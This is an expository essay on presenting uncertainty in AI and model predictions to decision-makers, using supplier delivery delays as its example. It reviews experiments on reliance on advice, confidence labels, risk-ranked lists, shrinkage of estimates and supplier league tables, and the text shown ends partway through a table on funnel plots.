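Higher uncertainty lowered the weight in both rows, so people responded to the uncertainty itself. But a first guess inside the interval also lowered the weight in both columns, and this response is harder to defend. Holstein and colleagues point out that a less certain AI gives a wider interval, which confirms more people's guesses.

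For example, suppose a buyer first guesses that Order B will be 10 days late. That guess lies inside the 80% interval, which runs from 1 day early to 12 days late, so the buyer may see no reason to change it. But the model's median is 2 days late, and it gives only about a 13% chance of a delay longer than 10 days. A sentence such as "Your guess is possible, but about 87% of orders like this arrive sooner" would be more informative than showing that the guess is inside the interval. But buyers would have to enter a first guess, and few would want to do that for every order.

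Holstein and colleagues' experiments show that people respond to the width of an interval, but not that showing intervals leads to better estimates, because every participant saw an interval and the researchers did not measure whether reliance was appropriate. They also excluded answers in which people moved away from the advice or overshot it by more than a fifth, so the averages cover only answers in which people moved roughly as expected.

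### Whether the reason for the uncertainty matters

A wide interval should not always make the buyer rely less on the model. Suppose part of every delay is pure chance that neither the model nor the buyer can foresee. Call this part n, the rest of the model's error m and the rest of the buyer's error b. If the buyer gives the model a weight of w, the error of the final estimate is

wm + (1 − w)b + n.

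The chance part n doesn't depend on the weight, so it doesn't affect which weight is best. If m and b are independent and neither is early or late on average, the best weight is still B² / (B² + M²), where B and M are now the typical sizes of b and m. With B = 4 days and M = 2 days, the best weight is 0.8, whether the chance part is typically 1 day or 10. If the supplier is new to the model and M rises to 8 days, the best weight falls to 0.2.

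So the buyer has reason to prefer a personal guess when an interval is wide because the model lacks data, but not when it is wide because a supplier is erratic. A problem that the buyer can find out about but the model can't, such as a broken machine, is an exception and belongs in m rather than n.

People do not seem to make this distinction. In their first experiment, Holstein and colleagues told half of the participants that the uncertainty came from variation in the data, and the other half that it came from limits in the AI's knowledge. All participants had passed a test on what their label meant. The label had no significant effect on the weight of advice. People seemed to react somewhat more strongly to growing uncertainty when they were told it came from limits in the AI's knowledge, which would be sensible, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

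In the second experiment, showing separate ratings for variation in prices and gaps in knowledge did not change average reliance either. People who saw only the combined interval gave the advice an average weight of 0.48, compared with 0.45 for those who also saw the two ratings. Within the second group, a very high rating of either kind reduced the weight by about the same amount. In an exploratory analysis, people rejected advice outright more often when they saw separate ratings and one of them was high. This effect was statistically significant for variation in prices and just short of significance for gaps in knowledge.

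In an experiment reported in *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI system. Telling them about either kind of uncertainty reduced their reliance on the system compared with a group that was shown none, but telling them about randomness in the data reduced it more than telling them about limits in the AI's knowledge. If the participants couldn't foresee the randomness themselves, the limits in the AI's knowledge should have reduced their reliance more. Explaining the uncertainty also made people slightly more satisfied with the system and more likely to find it useful, so a display could do well in a user survey even if it reduced reliance for a poor reason.

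This fall in reliance also conflicts with the small rise that Gaertig and Simmons found, possibly because their intervals gave participants a range to use, while the insurance experiment drew attention to why the AI might be wrong. The tasks and participants also differed, so nobody can yet predict from these experiments whether a particular screen will raise or lower reliance.

Labels such as "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty" therefore seem unlikely to help a buyer. Explaining what to do might work better, though this needs testing. For an erratic supplier, the screen could show "Deliveries from this supplier vary a lot. Your own estimate is likely to be just as uncertain." For a new supplier, it could show "The model has seen only three deliveries from this supplier. If you know it well, rely more on your own estimate."

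### Good and bad business forecasts

An experiment can show whether a display helps people rely on advice appropriately only if it includes both good and bad advice. *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* (Daschner and Obermaier, 2025) did this with business forecasts and defined bad advice as advice less accurate than the person's own first forecast. The details here come from an earlier version of the work in Daschner's dissertation, *Essays on Trust, Behavior, and Decision-Making in the Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2023).

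In the first experiment, 205 people forecast next week's demand for a new product in nine countries. For each country, they made a first forecast, saw a single-number forecast from an algorithm or a human colleague, and gave a final forecast. The advice was more accurate than their own forecasts in seven countries. In the second country, the advice was 14% off, while people's first forecasts were off by a median of about 6%. In the seventh, the researchers deliberately made the advice 50% off, while people's own forecasts were typically 7% off.

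About half of the participants saw after each round how accurate their own forecasts and the advice had been. This feedback kept reliance high after good advice. The weight people gave to advice barely changed from one round to the next if they had feedback, but fell by 0.08 on average if they didn't. People with feedback then gave the two bad forecasts 0.155 more weight than people without it did. Feedback raised the use of both good and bad advice because a good record shows how accurate an adviser usually is, but not which forecasts will be wrong.

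The feedback also led people to react too late. After a bad forecast, people who had seen the result reduced the weight they gave the advice by 0.09 in the next round, when the advice was good again, while people without feedback increased it by 0.17. A buyer could make the same mistake by distrusting the next prediction because the last one was wrong.

Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that feedback can shift people's preferences in either direction, depending on the task. Earlier studies reported that it shifted preferences towards human judgment when people predicted from a set of cues, but towards algorithms when forecasts were based on past values over time.

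In Daschner's second experiment, 221 people made two demand forecasts with advice. The first piece of advice was 1.7% off, much better than people's own first forecasts, and the second was 18% off, much worse. People saw the advice as a single number, with a 70% interval, with a 99% interval, or with the ends of the 70% interval labelled as the best and worst case. Intervals helped people discount the bad advice, which is the most direct evidence here that intervals can help people rely on advice appropriately. Daschner and Obermaier also report that the benefit weakened as the intervals became less informative.

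A very wide interval is unlikely to help people spot bad advice, because it contains almost any plausible first guess. Under a bell curve, a 99% interval is about 2.5 times as wide as a 70% interval. The 75% and 95% intervals in the study by Gaertig and Simmons were equally persuasive, so width may matter more for helping people rely on advice appropriately than for making the advice persuasive. For the buyer's screen, this favors 80% intervals over 99% ones, provided the label makes clear how often outcomes fall outside them.

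However, the second experiment included only one good and one bad forecast, always in that order, so something else about the second chart might explain why the interval helped there. "Bad" also means that the advice turned out worse than the person's own forecast, which people couldn't know at the time. A sensible decision to follow such advice therefore counts against the person, as it does under the simple rule that Guo and colleagues criticize. The 50% error in the first experiment is a fairer test because the advice was far out of line with past demand, but that experiment didn't show intervals.

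### Confidence labels help only if they are informative

For yes-or-no predictions, a screen can show a confidence label instead of an interval, and these labels can have a large effect. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right on ten puzzles, and each piece of advice was labelled as high, moderate or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the label was high for correct advice or low for wrong advice. The reverse was true on seven, and the other five had moderate labels.

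The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label matched whether it was correct, but by only 2 points when the label didn't match. People tended to accept wrong answers that came with high confidence and reject correct ones that came with low confidence. They acted on the high or low label even though it was a good guide in only eight of 15 cases, little better than chance.

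The 20-point gain is much larger than a company should expect, because Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated when it matches whether that particular answer is right. No real model can guarantee such a match.

The form of the label may also matter. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* that showing uncertainty in ordered categories was more likely to calibrate people's use of the model in a college admissions task. Such categories are easy to act on, but this helps only when they carry real information, which the "low confidence" caption in the wildfire experiment did not.

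### Why a good signal may not improve decisions

Even an accurate signal that people understand and follow may not improve their decisions. Suppose the model predicts whether each order will miss its production date, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly. It is highly certain about 70% of the orders and right in 90% of those cases. For the remaining 30% it is uncertain and right in 60% of cases. A buyer who always follows it will be right in

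0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

of cases. Now suppose the buyer follows the model when it is certain and does something else when it isn't:

| What the buyer does with uncertain orders | Right on uncertain orders | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 60% | 81% |
| Uses own judgment, which is fairly good | 65% | 82.5% |
| Uses own judgment, which is weaker | 55% | 79.5% |
| Calls the supplier first | 80% | 87% |

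The buyers in the two middle rows use the signal in the same way, and both seem to have calibrated their reliance well, but one gains 1.5 percentage points and the other loses 1.5. The result depends on whether the buyer is right more than 60% of the time on the orders that are hard for the model, and the signal doesn't show this. Many of these orders will be hard for the buyer too, because they come from erratic suppliers.

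Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found a similar pattern in 2020, in an early study of confidence scores. According to Fregosi and colleagues, people were more likely to trust the AI's recommendations when its confidence was above 80% and more skeptical when it was below 60%. Holstein and colleagues add that this better-calibrated trust did not significantly improve performance. Judging by the numbers above, the participants were probably not much better than the AI when it was unsure, which may explain the result.

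Small lapses can also cancel the gain. Suppose the buyer with fairly good judgment also overrides the model on a tenth of the orders for which its prediction is certain, and is right on 70% of those instead of 90%. This lowers accuracy by 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4 percentage points, nearly all of the 1.5 gained on the uncertain orders. Even without these lapses, an experiment could easily miss a gain of 1.5 points, because detecting it reliably would take roughly 10,000 independent decisions in each group, far more than most of these studies collected.

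When the model is uncertain, a buyer gains little by switching to a personal guess, even a fairly good one. Calling the supplier helps more, as the last row of the table shows. If the call makes the buyer right in 80% of the uncertain cases, overall accuracy rises by 6 points, four times the gain from guessing. The label for these orders could therefore be "Check with the supplier" rather than "Low confidence". With 200 open orders, however, the model would be uncertain about 60, and the buyer has time to chase only about ten a day.

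## Sorting a list by predicted risk

A buyer who has time to chase only ten of 200 orders a day will usually sort them by predicted risk and work down from the top. Very small differences in predicted risk can then decide which suppliers get a call. If the 10th order has a 31.2% chance of exceeding its slack and the 11th has a 30.9% chance, the buyer will call the 10th order's supplier but not the 11th's.

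*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) describes the same rule for public programs such as housing vouchers. A planner ranks everyone by predicted risk and helps as many people from the top as the budget allows, so the cut-off depends on the budget. If the buyer is covering for a colleague and has time for only five calls, the orders ranked 6th to 10th no longer get a call, although nothing about those orders has changed.

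The buyer also needs to know how high an order's risk must be to justify a call. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the buyer has time for ten calls a day. If only four orders exceed 20%, the buyer should stop after four calls. If 35 do, 25 of them will get no call, which is a reason to add a second person. A line across the list at 20% would show the buyer how many orders justify a call that day.

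In Shirali and colleagues' mathematical model, waiting can make the ranking worse even though predictions about each person become more accurate over time. The people at highest risk are the easiest to identify, but they are also the first to suffer the harm, after which the planner can no longer help them. Those who remain are harder to rank. Something similar could happen with purchase orders, because by the time the model can reliably predict that a delivery will miss its date, it may be too late to expedite it.

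### How much list position matters

Some evidence from hospitals suggests that the order of a list changes what people do. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a review of 38 studies of software that flags urgent scans. Software that reordered the radiologists' worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notification cut it by 7.6%.

Reviewing a case sooner may not change its outcome. In the LungIMPACT trial, led by the London hospital trust UCLH, AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays at five English trusts so that radiologists could read them first (UCLH, 2026). The rest of the care pathway stayed the same. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed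 lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Reading an X-ray 13 hours sooner made little difference when patients typically waited weeks for the next step. Similarly, calling a supplier a day earlier will achieve little if the supplier revises its production plan once a month.

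People may also favor items simply because they are at the top of a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click studies that document this position bias in search results, and found it to be stronger in people than in AI agents. But searchers choose one or two results and ignore the rest, while a buyer is supposed to work through ten orders, so this research doesn't show whether a buyer examines the 9th order less carefully than the 1st.

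### Orders the model can't separate

A ranking implies that the 10th order is riskier than the 11th, but the model's predictions are often too imprecise to distinguish them. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, had the same problem when they graded 97 large US employers on racial discrimination. They had sent the companies about 84,000 fictitious job applications with distinctively Black or white names and measured how often each employer responded. The estimates for single companies were noisy, so a ranking from 1st to 97th would have contained many mistakes.

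Their solution starts with one pair. Suppose that putting two companies in the right order earns a reward of r, putting them in the wrong order costs 1, and calling them a tie earns nothing. If the proposed order has probability p of being right, it is better than a tie when

rp > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + r).

Kline and colleagues gave a wrong ranking four times the weight of a correct one (r = 1/4), so they ranked one company above another only if the order was at least 80% likely to be right. They applied this weighting to all pairs at once, took each company's industry into account, and sorted the 97 employers into four grades. They expected about 5% of pairs to be in the wrong order, and the grades accounted for 47% of the variation between companies in how much they discriminated. Beside each grade, they showed the estimated level of discrimination and its uncertainty.

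A company can apply the same 80% rule to purchase orders. Suppose the model's estimate of each order's risk has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which an analyst could estimate by retraining the model on different samples of past orders. If the errors are independent, the difference between two orders' estimates has a standard error of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points. An order shown at 40% then has about a 76% chance of being riskier than one shown at 35%, so the two count as tied. The chance is about 92% if the second order is shown at 30%. Two orders need to be about 6 points apart for the chance to reach 80%.

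This uncertainty is about the risk itself, so two orders aren't tied just because their prediction intervals overlap. The intervals for orders B and C overlap, but B had a 29% chance of exceeding its slack and C had a 74% chance.

Ties don't divide neatly into groups. If three orders have risks of 40%, 35% and 30%, the middle one ties with both of the others, but those two don't tie with each other. Kline and colleagues dealt with this by searching for the set of grades that scored best over all pairs. A simpler option for a buyer's screen is to shade only the orders that the model can't separate from the one at the cut-off, because other ties don't affect who gets a call. If the buyer can make ten calls and the 10th order has a 31% risk, the shading covers orders between about 25% and 37%. If those are the orders ranked 6th to 17th, the buyer calls about the top five and chooses five more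 from the 12 shaded orders. The buyer gives up almost nothing by choosing among these 12 on other grounds, such as a rumor about a factory or the size of the loss.

Without such a mark, people may accept an order that little evidence supports. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. When it tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't, and people moved further towards the AI's ranking. They did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. A conversation is more persuasive than a sorted table, so this is only indirect evidence about lists.

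### Why the top of the list disappoints

Sorting also moves orders whose risk the model overestimated toward the top of the list, which therefore includes many of these as well as many orders that really are likely to be very late.

Suppose the orders' true expected delays follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 days and a standard deviation of 3. (An order's true expected delay is the average it would have if the same delivery could happen many times.) Suppose the model's errors in estimating these delays are independent of them, average zero and also have a standard deviation of 3. An order shown at 14 days is then more than nine times as likely to be a 9.5-day order with an error of 4.5 days as a 14-day order with no error. A true expected delay of 14 days is very rare because it is 3 standard deviations above the mean, while a true expected delay of 9.5 days and an error of 4.5 days are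 each only 1.5 standard deviations above average.

The variance of the true delays is 3² = 9 and so is that of the errors, so only half of the variance in the predictions is real. On average, half of the distance between a prediction and the overall mean is therefore error:

5 + 0.5 × (14 − 5) = 9.5 days.

In general, if T is the standard deviation of the true values and E that of the errors,

expected true value = overall mean + b × (prediction − overall mean), where b = T² / (T² + E²).

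This is called shrinkage, and b is the shrinkage factor. Shrinkage moves a very noisy prediction nearly all the way to the mean but barely moves an accurate one. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions given to language models, uses the same formula to correct the apparent gains of the versions that scored best in its tests.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this disappointment occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. In the example, the model's errors average zero over all 200 orders and over all orders with a true expected delay of 14 days, but not over the orders it predicts will be 14 days late, which are the ones the buyer sees at the top. The ten highest predictions would average about 13.6 days, while the true expected delays of those orders would average about 9.3.

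The problem grows with the length of the list. If all the orders had the same expected delay, the highest of 3 predictions would overstate that delay by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the prediction error, the highest of 30 by 2.0 and the highest of 200 by 2.7. The problem shrinks when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their paper. The orders at the top are then more likely to belong there.

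If the errors are equally large for every order, shrinkage changes the predictions but not the ranking. If the errors differ in size, it can change the ranking too. Suppose the model predicts a 14-day delay for an order from a new supplier, with an error standard deviation of 6 days, and a 10-day delay for an order from a familiar supplier, with an error standard deviation of 1 day. The first prediction shrinks to 6.8 days and the second to 9.5, so the familiar supplier's order should rank higher. A list of uncorrected predictions tends to put new and small suppliers at the top because the model has the least data on them. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that choosing the best option and estimating how good it is are different aims that call for different corrections. The buyer needs the ranking to decide whom to call, and the planners need the size of the delay.

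None of this arises if the predictions are already calibrated, so that orders shown at 14 days are 14 days late on average. Training a model to minimize squared error on plenty of representative data tends to shrink the predictions already, because pulling in extreme predictions reduces the error. Shrinking them again would pull them in too far. To check calibration, an analyst can group held-out orders with similar predictions and compare their average predicted and actual delays. If orders predicted at about 14 days were 9.5 days late on average, the list needs correcting. As with coverage, small suppliers need a separate check. The effect can return after a successful check, for example if the screen shows the highest of several models' predictions for each order.

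Users could lose trust in the model if the list is not corrected. Smith and Winkler suggest that repeated disappointment may make decision-makers skeptical of the analysis. A buyer who works from the top sees mainly orders whose delays the model overstates, and would conclude after a few weeks that it exaggerates by about 4 days. Expediting some of those orders would strengthen the impression, because they would arrive even earlier. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the buyer might then stop using the model. If the buyer instead subtracts 4 days from every prediction, the predictions lower on the list become less accurate. For example, an order shown at 1 day late has an expected delay of 3 days, but the buyer would now expect it 3 days early. This account is plausible, but it needs testing on people who use such lists.

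### Probability, decile, color or rank

Many screens show a simpler score instead of the predicted probability. Suppose an order's chance of exceeding its slack is 30% in each of two weeks. In the first week most other orders are safe, and in the second a port has just closed.

| Format | Quiet week | Week after the port closure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 30% |
| Color with fixed limits (amber from 20% to 50%) | Amber | Amber |
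| Decile, recalculated weekly (10 = riskiest tenth) | 10 | 6 |
| Rank | 1st of 200 | 85th of 200 |

If a 400 fee prevents an 8,000 loss, it is worth paying in both weeks, even though the rank and decile make the order look urgent in one and ordinary in the other. A rank shown without a probability can also make an order look more urgent than it is. In a very quiet week, the first of 200 orders might have a 3% chance of being harmfully late, and a buyer who sees "1st" may well pay a fee that isn't worth it.

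Colors with fixed limits keep their meaning from week to week, but 21% and 49% get the same color while 49% and 51% get different ones. Designers also have to choose the limits, and no single choice suits orders with different losses. With the fee of 400, the right limit is 5% for order B and 100% for order C.

Another weakness of deciles and similar scores is that equal steps in the score can represent very unequal steps in risk. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant less than 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14% and a score of 20 meant 48%. Moving from 15 to 20 thus added 34 percentage points, compared with about 14 for moving from 1 to 15. Even a child with the highest score was slightly more likely than not to stay at home. The social workers knew that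 the scores were uneven, and the screen showed the probability in its bottom-left corner, but they appear to have discussed only the score. Adding the probability in small print may therefore not be enough.

Few experiments have tested which format works best in a list. In *Communicating Data Quality in On-Demand Curation*, Kumari, Achmiz and Kennedy (2016) asked 14 people, mostly computer science students, to rank three products from a table of ratings, some of them uncertain. The researchers chose the ratings so that one ranking was clearly the most sensible.

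| How the table marked uncertain values | Share of rankings that matched the expected one |
|---|---|
| No uncertain values | 85% |
| A range, such as 4.5 ± 0.5 | 89% |
| Asterisk | 73% |
| Red background | 56% |
| Red text | 45% |

In a pilot study that used colors to show uncertainty rather than risk, most participants ignored values on a red background except to break ties, and about half had a strong negative reaction to them. With a range, participants could see that the uncertainty was usually too small to matter. Ordered categories seemed to help people calibrate their reliance in a college admissions task, but that task also concerned uncertainty. None of these studies showed people the same risks as probabilities, deciles, colors and ranks to compare how well they worked through a list with each format.

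The main reason to show the probability is therefore that it is the only one of the four formats the buyer can compare directly with the fee and the loss. The list can still be sorted by rank, since a row's position already shows its rank, and a color can mark the orders worth a call.

### A score that helped although staff did not follow it

Grimon and Mills tested their score in a Colorado county where social workers decide each weekday morning which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The researchers randomly assigned households, so that the social workers could see the score for only some of them. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

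Teams of about five people read the report aloud, checked the score and discussed the case until they agreed. They investigated about 30% of reports. The model mainly used the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation, which only the team had. Checking the score was voluntary, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

When teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury (0.034 fewer per child, against an average of 0.166). This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. The share of children with the worst outcomes was 60% lower, but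 the researchers had not planned this comparison. Together, the results point to a real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

The teams investigated the same share of reports with and without the score, and in both groups high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than low-scoring ones, so the teams were not working down the scores. Their decisions still seem to have improved. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, so the teams were better at recognizing which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries in a larger share of the families they visited, about 5 percentage points above the 6% found without the score.

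According to the meeting notes, teams more often mentioned who lived in the household and how the family's situation had changed when they had the score. The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes or a discussion of at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by summarizing the family's history, which let the team focus more on the new allegation. They can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, reminded people to think about the history.

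They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the algorithm, outcomes would have been no better than when teams had the score. Making investigation mandatory at the highest scores would also have added little, because teams with the tool were already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed help. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only 0.1 above with it.

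### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) varied which score people saw, whereas Grimon and Mills varied whether people saw one at all. A highly selective US university that had stopped requiring test scores gave its admissions officers each applicant's predicted chance of admission, as a decile from 1 to 10. The researchers built two models with the same method and inputs, training one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate.

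The two models placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles. The average difference was about 1.5 deciles, and disagreement was most common in the middle of the range. A company could use the same comparison to find near-ties among purchase orders, since the ranking of two purchase orders means little if it reverses when the analyst adds a year of data.

For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Officers did admit applicants with higher displayed scores more often, but apparently because the strengths that raised the scores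 also impressed the officers, rather than because the officers relied on the scores.

Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions hardly depended on which score the officers saw, and their data rule out an effect much larger than 1 percentage point. But the base rate was only 4%, so a 1-point effect would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter. Most disagreements between the scores were also just one or two deciles, so the trial mainly tested small differences. Officers might have reacted if they had seen a score of 9 instead of 2.

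### Good judgment or disuse

People who aren't swayed by a score may be using it well or ignoring it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or took them seriously but understood that a difference of one decile means little. The second would be good judgment, since the difference in this case was arbitrary. But if the officers ignored every score, they would also have ignored differences that mattered. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the researchers couldn't check whether the officers' independence made the class better or worse.

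Child protection is a better test because outcomes show whether people depart from the score in the right cases. The Colorado teams did not follow the scores, but children did better when the teams had the scores, so this was not disuse.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows more directly that staff can notice when a score is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a similar score from 1 to 20 that the county gave its hotline staff in 2016. The fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a history, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. The researchers later calculated the correct scores, which staff had never seen, and found that staff decisions matched them better than the scores on the screen.

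Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Of the families investigated, more than half in the first group received services, compared with 15% in the second, which suggests that staff had picked the right cases. If the predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. They still investigated only 66% of the labelled cases, and 57% of those labelled wrongly. So staff noticed some of the wrong labels but followed most of them, and they corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high.

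De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff could do this because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score might do worse. Most of the errors were also small. Because the fault was an accident, the study can't show which of these conditions mattered.

Departing from risk scores can also do harm. Lee and colleagues describe a study of Kentucky judges who could override a default based on risk scores. The judges overrode it to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia, judges used risk scores less over time, and the scores did not bring the expected gains in public safety.

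The buyer has some of the same advantages as the child protection staff, such as knowing about the broken machine when the model is working from the supplier's history. To preserve that advantage, the screen should make the underlying records easy to open, including the supplier's confirmed dates and the latest shipping events, so that the buyer can notice when the model has used a wrong record. Buyers who join after the model arrives may need practice at judging orders without it.

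But the Colorado teams discussed every report, and people reviewed every college application, whatever the score. A buyer working from a sorted list may never open the order ranked 140th, so even a buyer with good judgment could miss a risky order that the model wrongly placed near the bottom. The field trials therefore provide encouraging evidence about how an experienced buyer will treat the orders they open, but little evidence about the rest.

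One remedy is to reserve two of the ten daily calls for orders below the cut-off that the buyer has some other reason to worry about. This makes little difference to the predicted risk covered if the 9th and 10th orders are nearly tied with those below them. If those two orders each have a 31% chance of a harmful delay, and the buyer instead calls about two orders at 28%, each call is 3 percentage points less likely to concern a harmful delay. A single email about a factory fire could easily raise the risk of the order ranked 140th by far more than that. The screen can also move an order up the list when the buyer records such news, so the buyer doesn't have to remember it.

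## Summarising predictions by supplier

A sorted list of orders helps the buyer decide which supplier to call today. A supplier page helps with decisions made a few times a year, such as what terms to negotiate, which supplier should make a new part and which factories to audit. These decisions depend on how a supplier performs over many orders, so the page and the list can rank suppliers differently. Suppose one supplier has ten open orders, each with a 10% chance of being harmfully late, and another has a single order with a 60% chance. The single order belongs at the top of today's list, but the company should expect more harmfully late orders from the supplier with ten (1, compared with 0.6).

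The expected number of late orders is the sum of the predicted chances, but the actual number can differ from it more if the orders share a cause of delay. If ten orders each have a 10% chance of being late, the expected number is 1. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least three orders will be late is 7%. If the only risk is a strike that would delay every order, there is a 10% chance that all ten will be late. The expected number doesn't show this difference, so the page should also warn the buyer about shared risks, such as a single factory or port.

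### Why small suppliers fill both ends of a league table

A league table ranks suppliers from best to worst, usually by their share of late orders. When a supplier has few orders, that share is mostly luck. Suppose every supplier's true rate of late orders is 20%. Among 100 suppliers with four orders each, about 41 will have no late orders and about 18 will have at least half their orders late. A supplier with 200 orders will nearly always have a late share between 14% and 26%. The small suppliers will therefore fill the top and bottom of the table, although all the suppliers are equally good.

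Chance variation in a share shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as the mathematician Abraham de Moivre showed in 1730. Wainer named *The Most Dangerous Equation* after this formula because ignorance of it has done so much harm. In an example from the economist Alex Tabarrok, reported by Gelman (2005), North Carolina gave awards to the schools that improved their test scores most. Among the smallest tenth of schools, 27% had won the highest honors, compared with about 1% of the largest tenth. The worst results also came from the smallest tenth, so parents would be wrong to conclude from the awards that small schools are better.

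### Shrinking each supplier's rate

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which the buyer's list of orders may also need. For a late rate, the analyst can add a number of imaginary orders to each supplier's record, with the company's overall late rate. Statisticians call this a prior. With an overall rate of 20% and a prior worth 20 orders, each supplier gets 20 extra orders, 4 of them late:

| | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
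|---|---|---|
| Late orders | 2 of 4 | 60 of 200 |
| Raw late rate | 50% | 30% |
| With the 20 imaginary orders | 6 of 24 | 64 of 220 |
| Shrunken estimate | 25% | 29% |
| Plausible range for the true rate (80%) | 14% to 37% | 25% to 33% |

Supplier X looked far worse than Y but now has the lower estimate, because X's own four orders make up only a sixth of its total of 24, while Y's own record makes up more than 90% of Y's total.

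The size of the prior depends on how much suppliers really differ. If true rates have an average of r and a standard deviation of T, the prior is worth

r(1 − r) / T² − 1 orders.

A prior worth 20 orders corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points between suppliers. If suppliers differ more than that, the prior should be worth fewer orders. The analyst has to estimate T from the data, after subtracting the variation due to chance. In this example, Y gets the higher estimate with any prior worth nine orders or more.

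The reversal doesn't prove that Y is worse than X. Under these assumptions, the chance that Y has the higher true rate is only about two in three, so the two suppliers would be tied under the 80% rule that Kline and colleagues used for employers. But Y's true rate is almost certainly higher than the overall rate of 20%, and the buyer can mention this in a negotiation. The chance that X's true rate is higher than the overall rate is about 70%, and four orders are too few to support a complaint.

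Luck can also distort negotiated targets. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes English hospitals that had to reduce infections from a single baseline year. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 cases the year before the baseline and 23 in the baseline year. Over the next four years it had 40, 41, 38 and 17, and missed its target in three of those years. A supplier whose contract sets targets from its luckiest year can likewise miss them without getting any worse. A baseline from several years, or a shrunken estimate, would be fairer.

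### When shrinkage hides a bad supplier

Shrinkage assumes that a supplier with few orders resembles the average supplier. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) criticizes a similar assumption about hospitals in Hospital Compare, a US government website whose model shrank estimated death rates after heart attacks, putting small hospitals close to the national average. Earlier research had found that patients tend to die more often at hospitals that treat few cases. According to Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals*, average mortality was 28% at small hospitals and 12% at large ones. Researchers got more accurate predictions by adding the number of patients and other hospital characteristics to the model.

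A company can similarly shrink new suppliers' estimates towards the average for new suppliers. If that average is 35%, Supplier X's estimate is (2 + 7) / 24, or about 38%, which puts X above Y again. The choice of comparison group can matter more than anything in X's own record, so the page should name the group.

Even with the right group, shrinkage makes the estimate for an exceptionally bad new supplier rise slowly. If the supplier delivers 60% of its orders late and the analyst shrinks towards 20%, the estimate will typically take 20 orders to reach 40%. The page should therefore show the raw count beside the estimate, for example "2 of 4 orders were late. That is too few to judge, but the late rate is probably between 14% and 37%." A buyer choosing a supplier for a critical part may reasonably start with a small order because of that uncertainty.

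### Funnel plots

A funnel plot makes the effect of small numbers visible without changing the raw rates. Each supplier is a dot, with its number of orders on the horizontal axis and its late rate on the vertical one. A horizontal line marks the overall rate r, and control limits on either side show how far chance could move a supplier with n orders:

r ± k × √(r(1 − r) / n),

where k is usually 2 or 3. With r = 20%, the limits are:

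| Orders | Limits with k = 2 | Limits with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
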